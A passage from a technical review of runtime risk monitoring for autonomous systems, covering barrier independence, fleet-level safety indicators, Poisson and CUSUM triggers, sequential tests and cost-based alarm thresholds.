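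To address the shortage of dangerous scenes, Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022) used the results of earlier simulations to choose later ones in *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems*. High-risk scenes made up 83% and 92% of those chosen by their two search methods, compared with 66% for random sampling. But half of the risk score came from ReSonAte's estimate, so the search could miss dangers that the estimate did not capture. Barriers also look less effective in scenes selected for danger than they are in ordinary driving, and engineers have to correct for this before using the results as probabilities.

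ReSonAte's own calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs increased the time for each cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds on a powerful desktop computer. At 54 km/h, the car travels almost 3 m in that extra time. A designer therefore has to include the input monitors when checking whether a risk monitor is fast enough.

### When barriers fail together

Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities requires the barriers to fail independently, and multiplying confidences requires similar independence. Hartsell and colleagues state this assumption, and their car partly satisfies it because the neural network uses cameras and the emergency braking uses radar. But both barriers send commands through the same motion controller and brakes, so worn brakes could make both stop the car too late.

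With the same two threats a minute and the same individual failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, the true rate depends heavily on how often the barriers fail together:

| Relationship between the barriers | Probability that both fail | Collisions per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| One threat in 50 meets a shared fault that disables both; otherwise independent | 0.035 | 0.07 |
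| Whenever the better barrier fails, so does the other | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The last row is the worst case, because the two barriers cannot fail together more often than the more reliable one fails. It is five times the estimate that assumes independence. For any two barriers, the true rate is at most that estimate divided by the failure probability of the less reliable barrier. With failure probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01, the true rate could be 100 times the estimate. The independence assumption therefore matters most for systems with good barriers, which are the ones likely to gain approval.

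A shared cause doesn't make the calculation wrong if the monitor observes it and the barrier probabilities account for it. If rain weakens both barriers, the monitor can multiply their failure probabilities in rain. The result can be wrong when the monitor doesn't observe the shared cause, such as brake wear in a system that measures only cameras, radar and weather.

The way engineers test the second barrier also affects the estimate. Hartsell and colleagues' method counts how often emergency braking fails after the car has approached an obstruction too fast. If the neural network's own failures produced those situations, the count reflects any tendency of the two barriers to fail together, and multiplying is correct. If engineers instead create the situations by switching the network off, worn brakes will be no more common in the test than usual, and the count will be too low.

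A related error can arise when the current conditions are unknown and the monitor has to average over the possibilities. Suppose rain is as likely as dry weather. The first barrier fails with probability 0.1 in dry weather and 0.7 in rain, and the second with probability 0.2 in dry weather and 0.4 in rain. Averaging each barrier first puts the probability that both fail at 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12. Multiplying within each kind of weather and then averaging gives the correct value, 0.15. One of the published ReSonAte equations averages the two sides of the bow-tie separately, so designers who use it under uncertainty should multiply before averaging. The error disappears when the conditions are known, as Hartsell and colleagues assume.

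Engineers can avoid assuming that two barriers fail independently by building a Bayesian network in which a shared cause has arrows to both. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) builds a network from the chain of events around a hazard and runs it live in a simulated parking task. Engineers still have to identify the shared cause and estimate how often it occurs.

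### Including severity

Hartsell and colleagues define risk as likelihood times severity, but their monitor updates only the likelihood. It puts every collision in the same severity class, so one at 5 km/h counts the same as one at 50 km/h. They leave updating severity to future work.

*Risk-Informed Path Planning* (Gezer, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for autonomous ships that accounts for the severity of accidents. For any position on a possible route, a Bayesian network estimates the probability of a collision or a grounding at each level of severity. The designers give each level a weight from 0, for negligible harm, to 1, for the worst. The risk score for each type of accident is the sum of its probabilities, each multiplied by the weight for that level.

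The score makes routes easy to compare, but frequent minor harm and rare disasters can receive the same score. With a weight of 0.1 for minor damage and 1 for a lost ship, a 14% chance of minor damage scores 0.014. A 4% chance of minor damage combined with a 1% chance of losing the ship also scores 0.014. A designer who considers the second case worse has to increase the weight for a lost ship or set a separate limit on the probability of losing the ship.

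The planner combines the scores for collision and grounding as if the two accidents were independent, although they have common causes in the network. Scores of 0.3 and 0.2 give 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.44. If these were probabilities and the accidents tended to happen in the same conditions, the chance of at least one accident would be lower, possibly as low as 0.3. The independence assumption would then overstate the risk, whereas assuming that barriers fail independently understates it.

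A planner also needs many more risk calculations than a monitor that assesses only the present. If the planner has ten seconds to find a route and must check 10,000 positions, each calculation can take at most a millisecond. Gezer and colleagues provided a formula for this limit and checked it in a simulated harbour entry.

### Tests on real vehicles

The choice of risk measure can change what a vehicle does. *Evaluating the effect of risk metrics for supporting operational decision-making* (Kristensen, Maidana and colleagues, 2025) tested an autonomous surface vessel as it followed an underwater vehicle in the Trondheimsfjord in Norway. Each of the three measures it compared, expected economic loss, risk to an individual person, and the probability of a hazardous event, influenced the planned path. A monitor's designer therefore has to justify the measure as well as the probabilities. *A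 Systematic Review of Risk Metrics for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Utne, 2025) surveyed the options, and Gezer and colleagues cite it as evidence that the choice remains unsettled.

Tolksdorf (2026) describes a car that accounts for uncertainty about where pedestrians are and where they will go, and chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest estimated risk. In real-world tests, it did this fast enough for urgent situations. The car can steer around a pedestrian as well as brake, so it can avoid some collisions that emergency braking alone would not. *Dynamic Safety Assurance of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* reports tests on a small remote-controlled car and in the CARLA simulator.

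Cheap hardware can be enough for the calculations. *SENTIL* (2026) reports that a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer, checked 60 safety requirements using live sensor data during two hours of driving on public roads. This software estimates the probability that requirements hold, so it is closer to a confidence monitor, but a risk monitor on a vehicle faces similar limits on computing power.

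Tests of this length can show that a monitor keeps up with the vehicle and changes its behaviour sensibly, but they cannot show that a low risk estimate is correct, because accidents are too rare.

### Trading safety margin for performance

Autonomous vessels provide a simple illustration of what a vehicle can gain by accepting more risk. Kaya, Gezer and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications*, simulated a vessel whose planner balances a short route against the estimated probability of collision or grounding. They ran 50 trials at each setting:

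| Weight on a short route | Route length, compared with the first row | Average estimated hazard probability | Highest in any trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 4% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 5% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 77% | 15% | 51% |

Most of the saving comes from the first step, which shortens the route by 17% for an average hazard probability of 4%. But at least one trial at that setting had a hazard probability of 50%. Gezer and colleagues' later planner prevents this by rejecting any stretch of a route where the highest sampled risk score exceeds a fixed limit, even if the average is low. It can trade risk for distance only below that limit.

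Reich and Trapp want a vehicle to make this kind of trade-off while driving, especially when conditions are better than the worst case. Schneider and colleagues suggest that it could keep operating with a fault that poses little risk in the current situation, or adjust safety distances that engineers would otherwise fix in advance. They argue that fixed distances can be overcautious because human drivers often break them. A car that reacts to every violation may manoeuvre in ways that do not improve safety and could even reduce it.

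Denney and Pai object that such trades can start practical drift. Relaxing a safeguard usually causes no accident, so people take that as evidence that it was safe and relax another. They compare this to keeping up with traffic that is over the speed limit, which often goes well but is generally riskier. In their view, a safety case should always cover the worst credible outcome.

Denney and Pai, like Reich and Trapp, want to find out which safeguards an operator can relax without making the system less safe. But Denney and Pai would have people decide this between missions, using measured results, whereas Reich and Trapp would let the vehicle decide within seconds, using an estimate. Their disagreement therefore depends largely on how far anyone can trust a low estimate of risk.

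Underestimating risk does little harm when a monitor can only make the vehicle more cautious, because the normal safety margin is still there. If the monitor can reduce that margin, its low estimates have to be right, and these are the hardest to check. In the braking example, a car that always kept a 10 m gap when the chance of hard braking in two seconds was 1 in 100,000 would hit the vehicle in front about once every 56 hours. If the true probability were 1 in 10,000, it would do so every 5.6 hours. A missing hazard or an unnoticed shared cause also makes the estimate too low, so the vehicle would reduce its margin in the situations that the designers had failed to understand.

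*PRREACH* (2025) uses updated risk in a way that does not depend on reducing an approved margin. When a fault occurs in flight, the software calculates a new controller for the drone instead of switching to one prepared in advance. Over 100 trajectories, the new controllers reduced risk further on average and brought the drone closer to its destination. Both safety and performance improved because the new controllers used the drone's actual situation when the fault occurred, which the prepared controller did not.

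For vehicles that do reduce their margins, Schneider and colleagues keep a conventional safety mechanism as a last layer of defence in case the risk monitor is wrong. They expect a good monitor to make this layer almost unnecessary. Denney and Pai's concern still applies if the operator later relaxes the last layer because it hardly ever acts. The safety case should therefore state the smallest margin the monitor may choose and treat any change to that minimum as a change to the approved system. An SPI could count how often the last layer intervenes per 1,000 hours, separately for normal and reduced margins. If interventions become more common at reduced margins, the monitor is probably underestimating the risk, even if there have been no accidents.

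## Setting triggers on counts of events across a fleet

Engineers can derive an SPI's threshold and exposure from the target level of safety, but the resulting trigger may give many false alarms or miss real problems. They should therefore calculate its false-alarm and miss rates before adopting it.

### From a target to a threshold and an exposure

Denney and Pai convert the target directly into a count. Their target is one runway excursion per million taxi operations, so a second excursion within a million operations violates the indicator. An operator that records hours instead of operations can multiply the million by the average length of a taxi operation, which gives 100,000 hours if the average is six minutes.

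They also apply the target to a single operating context, such as taxiing at dusk on a wet runway. If a tenth of operations take place in that context, it accounts for 100,000 of every million operations, so the indicator for that context allows at most one excursion in 100,000.

This gives one context the whole allowance. If an operator did the same for ten contexts, each with a tenth of the operations, the fleet could have ten excursions in a million operations without violating any of the ten indicators. The operator has to divide the allowance among the contexts to stay within the target. An equal division would allow each context one excursion in a million of its own operations, which take ten times as long to accumulate as a million across the fleet.

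### Sharing the target among barriers

Engineers can also divide the target along the bow-tie diagram. Suppose the dusk context has an allowance of one excursion in 100,000 operations, and its two threats, a controller malfunction and hidden markings, get half each. Denney and Pai assume that the markings disappear in one operation in 20 and that perception failover fails a quarter of the time. The other barriers on this path may then fail together at most once in 2,500 times. Two barriers could achieve this if each failed one time in 50, independently of the other:

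| Barrier, in the order they act | Highest accepted failure rate | Operations in this context per demand |
|---|---|---|
| Perception failover | 1 in 4 | 20 |
| Runtime monitoring | 1 in 50 | 80 |
| Emergency braking | 1 in 50 | 4,000 |

Fleet data accumulates much faster for the early barriers than for emergency braking, which acts only when the others have failed. The operator will probably need deliberate tests as well as field data to assess emergency braking.

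Checking the parts separately also lowers confidence in the combined result somewhat. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule for combining them. If an operator has 97.5% confidence in an upper limit on how often the threat occurs, and 97.5% in a limit on how often the barriers fail, it can have at least 95% confidence in the product of the two limits.

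Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, set a threshold for each component from a *fault tree*, a diagram of the failures that can combine to cause a hazard. They calculate how high one component's failure rate could go before the system missed its target, if all other components stayed the same. In their example, the target for an automated factory vehicle is a probability of at most 10⁻⁷ an hour of losing obstacle detection, and the calculated probability is 7.36 × 10⁻⁸. With that margin, the control system's failure rate could rise from 4 × 10⁻¹³ to 3.41 × 10⁻¹² an hour.

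Each of these calculations gives all the slack to one component, so two components could both stay just below their maximum while the system missed its target. The control system's limit is also too low to check with field data, because a million control systems would have to run for about 100 years without a failure to give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the limit.

### How often the trigger fires

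Counts of rare, independent events follow a *Poisson distribution*. If a fleet should have *m* events on average, the chance of exactly *x* is e^(−*m*) · *m*^*x* / *x*!, where *x*! is the product of the whole numbers up to *x*. With a true rate of one excursion per million operations, the chance of none in a million operations is 37%, and the chance of exactly one is also 37%. The trigger fires in the remaining 26% of periods, although the fleet is exactly on target. The table compares this trigger with two alternatives:

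| True rate, compared with the target | At most 1 in 1 million | At most 3 in 1 million | At most 15 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 9% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |
| Equal | 26% | 2% | 5% |
| Twice | 59% | 14% | 84% |
| Three times | 80% | 35% | 99.8% |
| Ten times | Over 99.9% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Raising the threshold to three excursions removes most of the false alarms, but the trigger then misses a tripled rate about two times in three. A longer exposure reduces both false alarms and misses, but it means waiting for ten million operations. The operator should investigate each excursion in the meantime, since one excursion can reveal a fault even when it is weak evidence about the rate.

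These percentages also assume that someone records every event. If the fleet recorded only half of its events, the trigger in the first column would detect a tripled rate 44% of the time instead of 80%. Missed records are unlikely for excursions but common for subtler events that software has to find in driving data. *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023) notes that imperfect detection makes the uncertainty in such rates harder to calculate. Clustered events, such as several excursions in one storm, cause more false alarms than the table shows.

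### Showing that the fleet meets its target

A period without excursions is weak evidence of safety. If the target is one excursion per million operations, a fleet with three times that rate still has about a 5% chance of no excursions in a million operations. A million operations without an excursion therefore rule out only rates above about three per million with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one per million takes about three million operations without an excursion.

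Betschinske and colleagues take the general formula from ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. If *A* is the highest accepted event rate and α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is too dangerous, the system needs −ln(α)/*A* of exposure without an event to pass. With α = 0.05, this is 3.0/*A*.

If an event occurs before the test ends, the system fails, and the operator may not simply extend the test. Suppose an operator plans for three million operations, has one excursion and decides to continue to 4.7 million, the right exposure for a test that allows one excursion from the start. A fleet whose event rate is exactly at the limit had a 5% chance of passing the original test. The option to continue raises that chance to 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it more.

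For cars, driving enough miles can be impractical. Perren and colleagues calculate that automated vehicles would have to drive about 612 million miles without a death to match the fatality rate on British urban roads. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 20 mph would take almost 35 years to cover that distance.

A dangerous fleet can be detected much sooner than a safe one can be confirmed. A fleet with ten times the target rate of runway excursions has its second after 200,000 operations on average. A fleet at the target rate has less than a 2% chance of two or more in that many operations. Perren and colleagues therefore recommend counting collisions from the start, even though the count can't show for decades that the vehicles are safe enough.

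### A trigger for one barrier

Barriers fail far more often than accidents happen, so the same arithmetic gives faster answers. Denney and Pai's indicator for perception failover allows at most 2 failures in 10 demands. They derive it from the barrier's 32 flight tests by adding one standard deviation to the mean success rate of 0.75. The result, 0.825, is the lowest success rate that they want the indicator to accept. But eight successes in ten is only 0.80, just short of that bound, so a strict reading would allow one failure. The table shows how often each version fires, along with a larger sample:

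| True failure rate | At most 2 in 10 | At most 1 in 10 | At most 32 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7% | 26% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.25 (as in the flight tests) | 47% | 76% | 4% |
| 0.40 | 83% | 95% | 94% |

Denney and Pai's trigger fires almost half the time even when the barrier works exactly as well as it did in the tests. This is partly because the extra standard deviation requires the barrier to do better than its baseline. That requirement is reasonable if the operator wants positive evidence before relying on the barrier. But an operator who used the trigger to detect deterioration would repeatedly send staff to look for a fault that isn't there.

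With 100 demands, the operator can detect the higher failure rate 94% of the time with few false alarms. If the markings disappear in one operation in 20, collecting 100 demands takes about 2,000 operations in the dusk context, whereas a trigger on excursions needs millions of operations.

The baseline is also uncertain. A barrier with a true failure rate of 33% could easily have failed only 8 of 32 tests. The trigger for 100 demands would then fire about half the time, even though the barrier had not changed. The alarm would still be useful because it would show that the safety case had assumed too low a failure rate.

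### Alert levels from past performance

Many aviation organisations have years of records for an indicator but no limit derived from a target. The *Safety Management Manual* (2018) of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes how to set triggers from the indicator's history. The operator sets each trigger at the mean of the previous period plus one or more standard deviations. Crossing a higher trigger often calls for more urgent action and involves more senior managers.

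ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* uses yearly rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation 0.5, which gives the three levels below. The percentages are the chance that the next year's rate exceeds each level when nothing has changed, if the rates follow a normal distribution:

| Alert level | Value in the example | With a long history | With four past values |
|---|---|---|---|
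| Mean + 1 standard deviation | 3.5 | 16% | 25% |
| Mean + 2 standard deviations | 4.0 | 2% | 11% |
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 4.5 | 0.1% | 5% |

Four values estimate the normal variation so roughly that even the highest level produces a false alarm about once in 20 years, instead of once in 700 or more. ICAO warns that triggers work best with ample data, and better for technical systems such as engines than for activities that depend on people. It does not require a trigger for every indicator. The air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA reported that ICAO aimed to publish a new edition of the manual before November 2026, so designers should check the current advice.

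Alert levels have three weaknesses as triggers for a safety case:

- An erratic history has a large standard deviation, so it produces a more lenient trigger, as ICAO acknowledges.
- Rare events give useless levels. After four years without an excursion, the mean and standard deviation are both zero, and any excursion exceeds all three levels.
- Recalculating the levels every year can hide practical drift. Suppose monthly rates scatter around an average of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average rises by 0.4 a year. Each year's average stays below the first alert level from the year before, yet after five years it has reached 5.

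An operator can prevent the drift by keeping the original baseline until someone justifies a new one. But the alert levels would still be based only on the fleet's own past, so they could miss a fleet that has always been too dangerous. Alert levels therefore suit frequent events with a long, stable record, when used alongside a fixed limit from the safety case.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

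A *control chart* plots an indicator over time and marks the limits of its normal variation. The simplest kind, the *Shewhart chart*, tests each value separately, as the alert levels do. It detects sudden, large changes but can miss a small one that persists.

A *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations. For increases, the running total after each new value *x* is:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *x* − μ − *k*)

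Here μ is the normal average and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives half a standard deviation for *k* and four standard deviations for *h* as common choices.

Suppose a fleet's aircraft pass the 2 m limit nine times a month on average, with a standard deviation of 3. Then *k* is 1.5 and *h* is 12, so the chart subtracts 10.5 from each month's count:

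| Month | Count | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 13 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 11 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 15 | 12.5 |

The CUSUM fires in the fifth month. No single count exceeds the second alert level of 15. A Shewhart chart with its limit at 18 would take about 14 months on average to detect an increase to 13 a month.

*Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) found a similar difference in escalator maintenance records. Its CUSUM chart detected a change by the 16th observation, with a limit strict enough to give one false alarm in about 3,000 observations. The Shewhart chart missed the change even with a limit that would give one false alarm in 50.

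For a barrier that either works or fails, a *Bernoulli CUSUM* updates a running total after every demand, so the operator does not have to wait for a batch of 100 demands to finish. If the chart is set to detect a rise in the failure rate from 0.25 to 0.4, each failure adds ln(0.4/0.25), or 0.47, and each success subtracts 0.22. The total tends to fall when the failure rate is 0.25 and rise when it is 0.4.

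A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) reports that designers usually have to find the right value by simulation because exact formulas are lacking. Many charts also require the designer to state the expected increase in advance. In *CGR-CUSUM*, Gomon and Nelissen (2022) developed a chart that estimates the increase from the data, and demonstrated it on Dutch records of joint replacements. This suits a new kind of vehicle, because nobody knows how large an increase a fault would cause.

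The operator also has to decide whether to reset the chart after an alarm. *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (2012) gives an example in which a process is faulty from time 20 to time 60. If the chart resets to zero after each alarm, it signals at times 33, 37, 49 and 56 and looks normal in between. If it keeps running with a cap on its total, it signals continuously from 33 to 66, which gives staff a better indication of whether a repair has worked. Without the cap, the signal lasts until 86, because the total climbs much higher and takes longer to fall.

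### Tests that allow checking at any time

Safety staff look at their data every week, but an ordinary statistical test is designed for a single look after a planned amount of exposure. Each extra look adds another chance of a false alarm. A *sequential test* accounts for repeated looks in advance, so staff can check whenever they like and stop the test when the evidence is strong enough.

One way to build such a test is with an *e-process*, a running score of the evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often anyone checks it. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains how to turn the score into a *confidence sequence*, a range for the true value that is updated as data arrive. A 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of never excluding the true value.

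For the runway target, a suitable score after *n* million operations and *x* excursions is 3^*x* · e^(−2*n*). It compares a rate of three per million with the target of one. Each excursion triples the score, and each million operations divides it by about 7.4. The table shows how many excursions each kind of test needs before it fires, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%:

| Operations | One planned check | Checks at any time |
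|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 3 | 4 |
| 1 million | 4 | 5 |
| 3 million | 7 | 9 |
| 10 million | 16 | 21 |

Allowing checks at any time raises the trigger by one excursion at first and by five after ten million operations, but the 5% then applies to the whole life of the test instead of a single period.

An operator can also use a sequential test to show that the fleet meets its target. A test designed for a fleet whose excursion rate is a third of the target needs about 4.5 million operations without an excursion, compared with 3 million for the fixed test. If an excursion occurs, the operator can continue the test, but the number of operations required rises by 1.6 million. This solves the problem Betschinske and colleagues describe, in which a single event ends the test.

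Sequential tests are less suited to detecting deterioration after a long good period. If a fleet had ten excursions in its first ten million operations and its excursion rate then tripled, the score would take about nine million more operations to reach 20. A test started at the time of the change would take about two million. A CUSUM avoids this delay because its total can't fall below zero. It is sensible to use a sequential test from the start of service, or after each major software update, and a CUSUM for later changes.

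The runway score assumes a constant rate under the target. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) extends the approach to rates that vary over time, using only event times.

### Many indicators at once

A safety case may have dozens of indicators, and their false alarms add up. If 50 independent indicators each have a 5% chance of a false alarm per period, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Staff would investigate an average of two or three false alarms per period, and might start to dismiss real alarms. Splitting each indicator by weather or time of day multiplies the number of indicators, and with it the number of false alarms.

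The simplest remedy is to make every trigger harder to set off. If each of 50 indicators has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false alarm falls to 5%. But the triggers then miss more real problems. For perception failover, the limit would have to rise from 32 to 39 failures in 100 demands, and the chance of detecting a failure rate of 0.4 would fall from 94% to 54%.

Acting only when a trigger fires in two successive periods has a smaller drawback. It reduces a 5% false-alarm rate to 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm among 50 triggers to 12%. The barrier trigger would still detect a failure rate of 0.4 in 88% of cases, but one period later. That delay is acceptable for an indicator of slow wear, but not for one whose violation could mean that people are in immediate danger.

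Another approach limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* applies this approach to many CUSUM charts at once. The approach suits an operator with enough staff to investigate several alarms, if most are real. Indicators tend to trigger together when they share a cause, such as a foggy month, so staff should look for a common explanation before opening several investigations.

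Operators can also use fewer indicators. Jaradat and Punnekkat rank components by how much more likely the hazard would become if each one failed. Engineers then review the list and may drop a component whose failure rate is already well known. ICAO recommends reconsidering indicators that duplicate others or always give the same value, such as zero. The advice about constant values does not suit an SPI for a rare accident, which should almost always be zero but still tests an important claim.

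### When there is no baseline

A new fleet has no history from which to calculate an average or alert levels. ICAO's *Safety Performance Management Methodologies Series Runway Excursion* recommends that the operator monitor for a period before setting a target. It suggests watching some indicators only for their trend, such as the number of reported runway surface defects. A rise in that number may mean that reporting has improved, and a fixed limit could discourage reporting.

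Human driving could provide a baseline for cars, but Perren and colleagues found little comparable data on near misses and other leading indicators. They suggest recording ordinary drivers in similar conditions. They also expect thresholds to be easier to set for a narrow operating domain, such as a slow shuttle on one known route, because unusual behaviour stands out more.

A threshold can be derived from the safety case without any fleet history. Betschinske and colleagues describe how to work back from a harm to a more frequent event that can lead to it, using unnecessary emergency braking as the example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer accepts one injury per 100 million km from this cause. Another vehicle is close behind in a tenth of cases, its driver cannot avoid a collision in a fifth of those, and half of the collisions injure someone. One unnecessary braking in 100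 then causes an injury, so the threshold is one per million km. Demonstrating that the system meets this threshold takes 3 million km without an unnecessary braking, compared with 300 million km without an injury to demonstrate the injury rate directly.

The shorter distance is only as reliable as the three fractions used to calculate it. Betschinske and colleagues warn that the fractions can depend on the system itself, since a car that brakes more often in dense traffic will more often have another vehicle close behind. The calculation also leaves out the uncertainty in each fraction. If other faults can cause the same injuries, the developer has to divide the accepted rate among all of them.

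The operator can use a threshold of this kind from the first day and add a CUSUM once there is enough data for a baseline. The standard error of a baseline is about half its value when it is built on four events and about a tenth when it is built on 100. The limit from the safety case should stay in force throughout, because if the fleet is unsafe from the start, its baseline will be an unsafe rate.

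## Setting triggers on a live confidence or risk score

A live monitor produces a new number several times a second, and its trigger turns each number into a decision to act or carry on. For the taxiing aircraft, Asaadi and colleagues treat the property as lost once the monitor gives at least a 30% probability that the offset is 2 m or more. They based this threshold on their industrial partners' engineering judgement and on conservative assumptions about how the aircraft behaves, aiming to keep it on the runway without stopping it too often. They don't quantify how bad each outcome would be or give a calculation for the 30% figure, so a reviewer has to work out what it implies.

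### The cost rule

Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, here a needless stop, and *M* the cost of a miss, here carrying on when the aircraft is beyond the limit. If the probability of a violation is *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F* and carrying on has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is cheaper when:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same rule to computer security alerts, and *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives it for allocating donor kidneys.

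If a miss costs as much as nine needless stops, the threshold is 10%. The rule also works backwards, so any threshold implies a cost for a miss:

| Threshold on the probability of a violation | Implied cost of a miss, in needless stops |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |

*ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that its developers tested on self-driving cars, among other systems. It intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below 30%, which means the probability of a violation exceeds 70%, as in the first row. The developers chose this threshold because it gave no false alarms on safe runs. If the probabilities are accurate, the threshold implies that a miss is less than half as bad as a needless intervention, which would be hard to justify in a safety case. The aircraft's 30% rule uses the probability of a violation, so it would be a threshold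 of 0.7 on this monitor's scale. Anyone comparing thresholds should check which probability each one refers to.

### Whether a miss is worth only 2.3 needless stops

Passing 2 m is not yet an accident, so the expected harm from a miss is the harm from a runway excursion multiplied by the chance that an uncorrected violation leads to one. A ratio of 2.3 would be far too low if every miss put the aircraft off the runway. If an excursion is as bad as 1,000 needless stops, the 30% threshold implies that about one uncorrected violation in 430 leads to an excursion.

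Asaadi and colleagues do not report what fraction of runs that fail the 1.5 m test end off the runway. In the simulated taxi runs by Fremont and colleagues, about one in five did. At that fraction, using the 30% threshold would mean treating an excursion as less bad than 12 needless stops, which is hard to defend. The fraction in service is probably lower, because many of those simulated runs began far from the centerline. In driving, according to *Simulating the Unseen*, countless encounters with less than 1.5 seconds to a collision also end safely, and researchers have not agreed on how short that time must be to count as dangerous.

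The aircraft also gets another chance to act a third of a second later, so a single missed decision does harm only through the delay. That harm is small when the aircraft has just begun to drift and large when it is about to leave the runway. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (2025) calculates when to abandon a mission for a monitor that gives both false alarms and misses. Some of the alternative policies it tested cost up to 13% more per mission.

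The 30% threshold is easiest to defend for an aircraft taxiing slowly on a wide, dry runway, with emergency braking as a further barrier. At 25 knots on a wet runway, a miss is more dangerous, so the threshold should be lower. Asaadi and colleagues partly account for this, because their commands to stop, slow down or continue also depend on a simple model of how likely an excursion is in the aircraft's current state.

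A lower threshold could also make the trigger fire when the monitor has no usable evidence and gives its default 22% probability of a violation. To set the threshold that low, the designers would have to consider a miss more than 3.5 times as bad as a needless stop.

### What the cost rule assumes

The rule works only if the monitor is calibrated. Suppose the trigger is set at 30%. If violations occur in only 20% of the moments when the monitor outputs 30%, that setting is right only if a miss is as bad as four needless stops, or 1.5 needless stops if violations occur in 40% of those moments.

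Designers can avoid relying on the probabilities by testing many thresholds on recorded data and keeping the one with the lowest total penalty. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) does this for a robot that either acts on its prediction or defers to a fallback, such as a person. When the penalty for an error is no larger than for a deferral, the robot should accept every prediction. When it is 20 times as large, the robot should defer whenever its uncertainty score exceeds 0.236. If the score were a calibrated probability of error, the threshold would be about 0.05, so a designer who calculated the threshold from the penalties alone could choose a poor one.

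The rule also assumes that the action works. *M* is the loss that acting would prevent, so an action that works half the time halves *M*. If a miss is as bad as nine needless stops, this raises the threshold from 10% to 18%. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* does not model fallback failures, so its thresholds may cause too many deferrals.

*RESCUE* (2026) tested whether acting on alarms helped robots whose learned controllers turn images and instructions into movements. With the most capable controllers, no monitor led to a clearly lower penalty than never intervening, even if it was good at telling failures from successes. Changing the action that an alarm triggered could improve the result with the same monitor. *RESCUE* also chose thresholds directly by penalty for eight combinations of monitor and action, and in five of them the chosen threshold gave no alarms on new data. These results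 show that a good detection score is not enough to justify a trigger, but not that intervention is useless in general.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of violations and gives a false alarm in 2% of the other decisions, as the aircraft's monitor did in the test at 11:45 in clear weather. Suppose also that one decision in 1,000 is a real violation. In 100,000 decisions, the results would be:

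| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 80 | 20 |
| No violation | 1,998 | 97,902 |

Of the 2,078 alarms, 80, or about 4%, are real. At three decisions a second, a six-minute taxi operation would have about 22 false alarms. Stopping for every alarm is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 25 times as bad as a needless stop. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.08%.

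If a monitor is calibrated and alarms only at outputs of 30% or more, at least 30% of its alarms must be real. A share of 4% therefore means that the monitor is not calibrated for service, perhaps because violations were much more common in the data used to build it. Suppose violations made up 10% of that data but only 0.1% of decisions in service. If nothing else differs, an output of 30% then corresponds to a real probability of about 0.4%. Designers often include many violations in the data so that the monitor can learn to recognise them, but they then have to correct its probabilities before applying the cost rule.

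The share of real alarms also changes with the conditions. If one in 50 decisions made in fog is a violation, 45% of the same monitor's alarms in fog are real. An operator who judged the alarms by their overall record might dismiss them in the conditions where they are most useful.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that check whether a driving model's planned path matches its written reasoning. The main test had 9 unsafe paths and 91 safe ones. One group of monitors flagged five or six of the unsafe paths but also 28 to 44 of the safe ones, so at most 18% of the alarms were for unsafe paths. If only one path in 1,000 were unsafe, the same error rates would reduce that share to at most about 0.2%.

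### Counting back from the moment of harm

An alarm has to leave enough time for the response to work. Asaadi and colleagues allow two seconds between passing the 2 m limit and leaving the runway, at the aircraft's maximum taxiing speed. Suppose that speed is 25 knots and the brakes slow the aircraft by 3 m/s². It then needs 27.6 m to stop, which it would cover in 2.14 seconds at full speed. With invented values for the brakes and the calculation, the time budget is:

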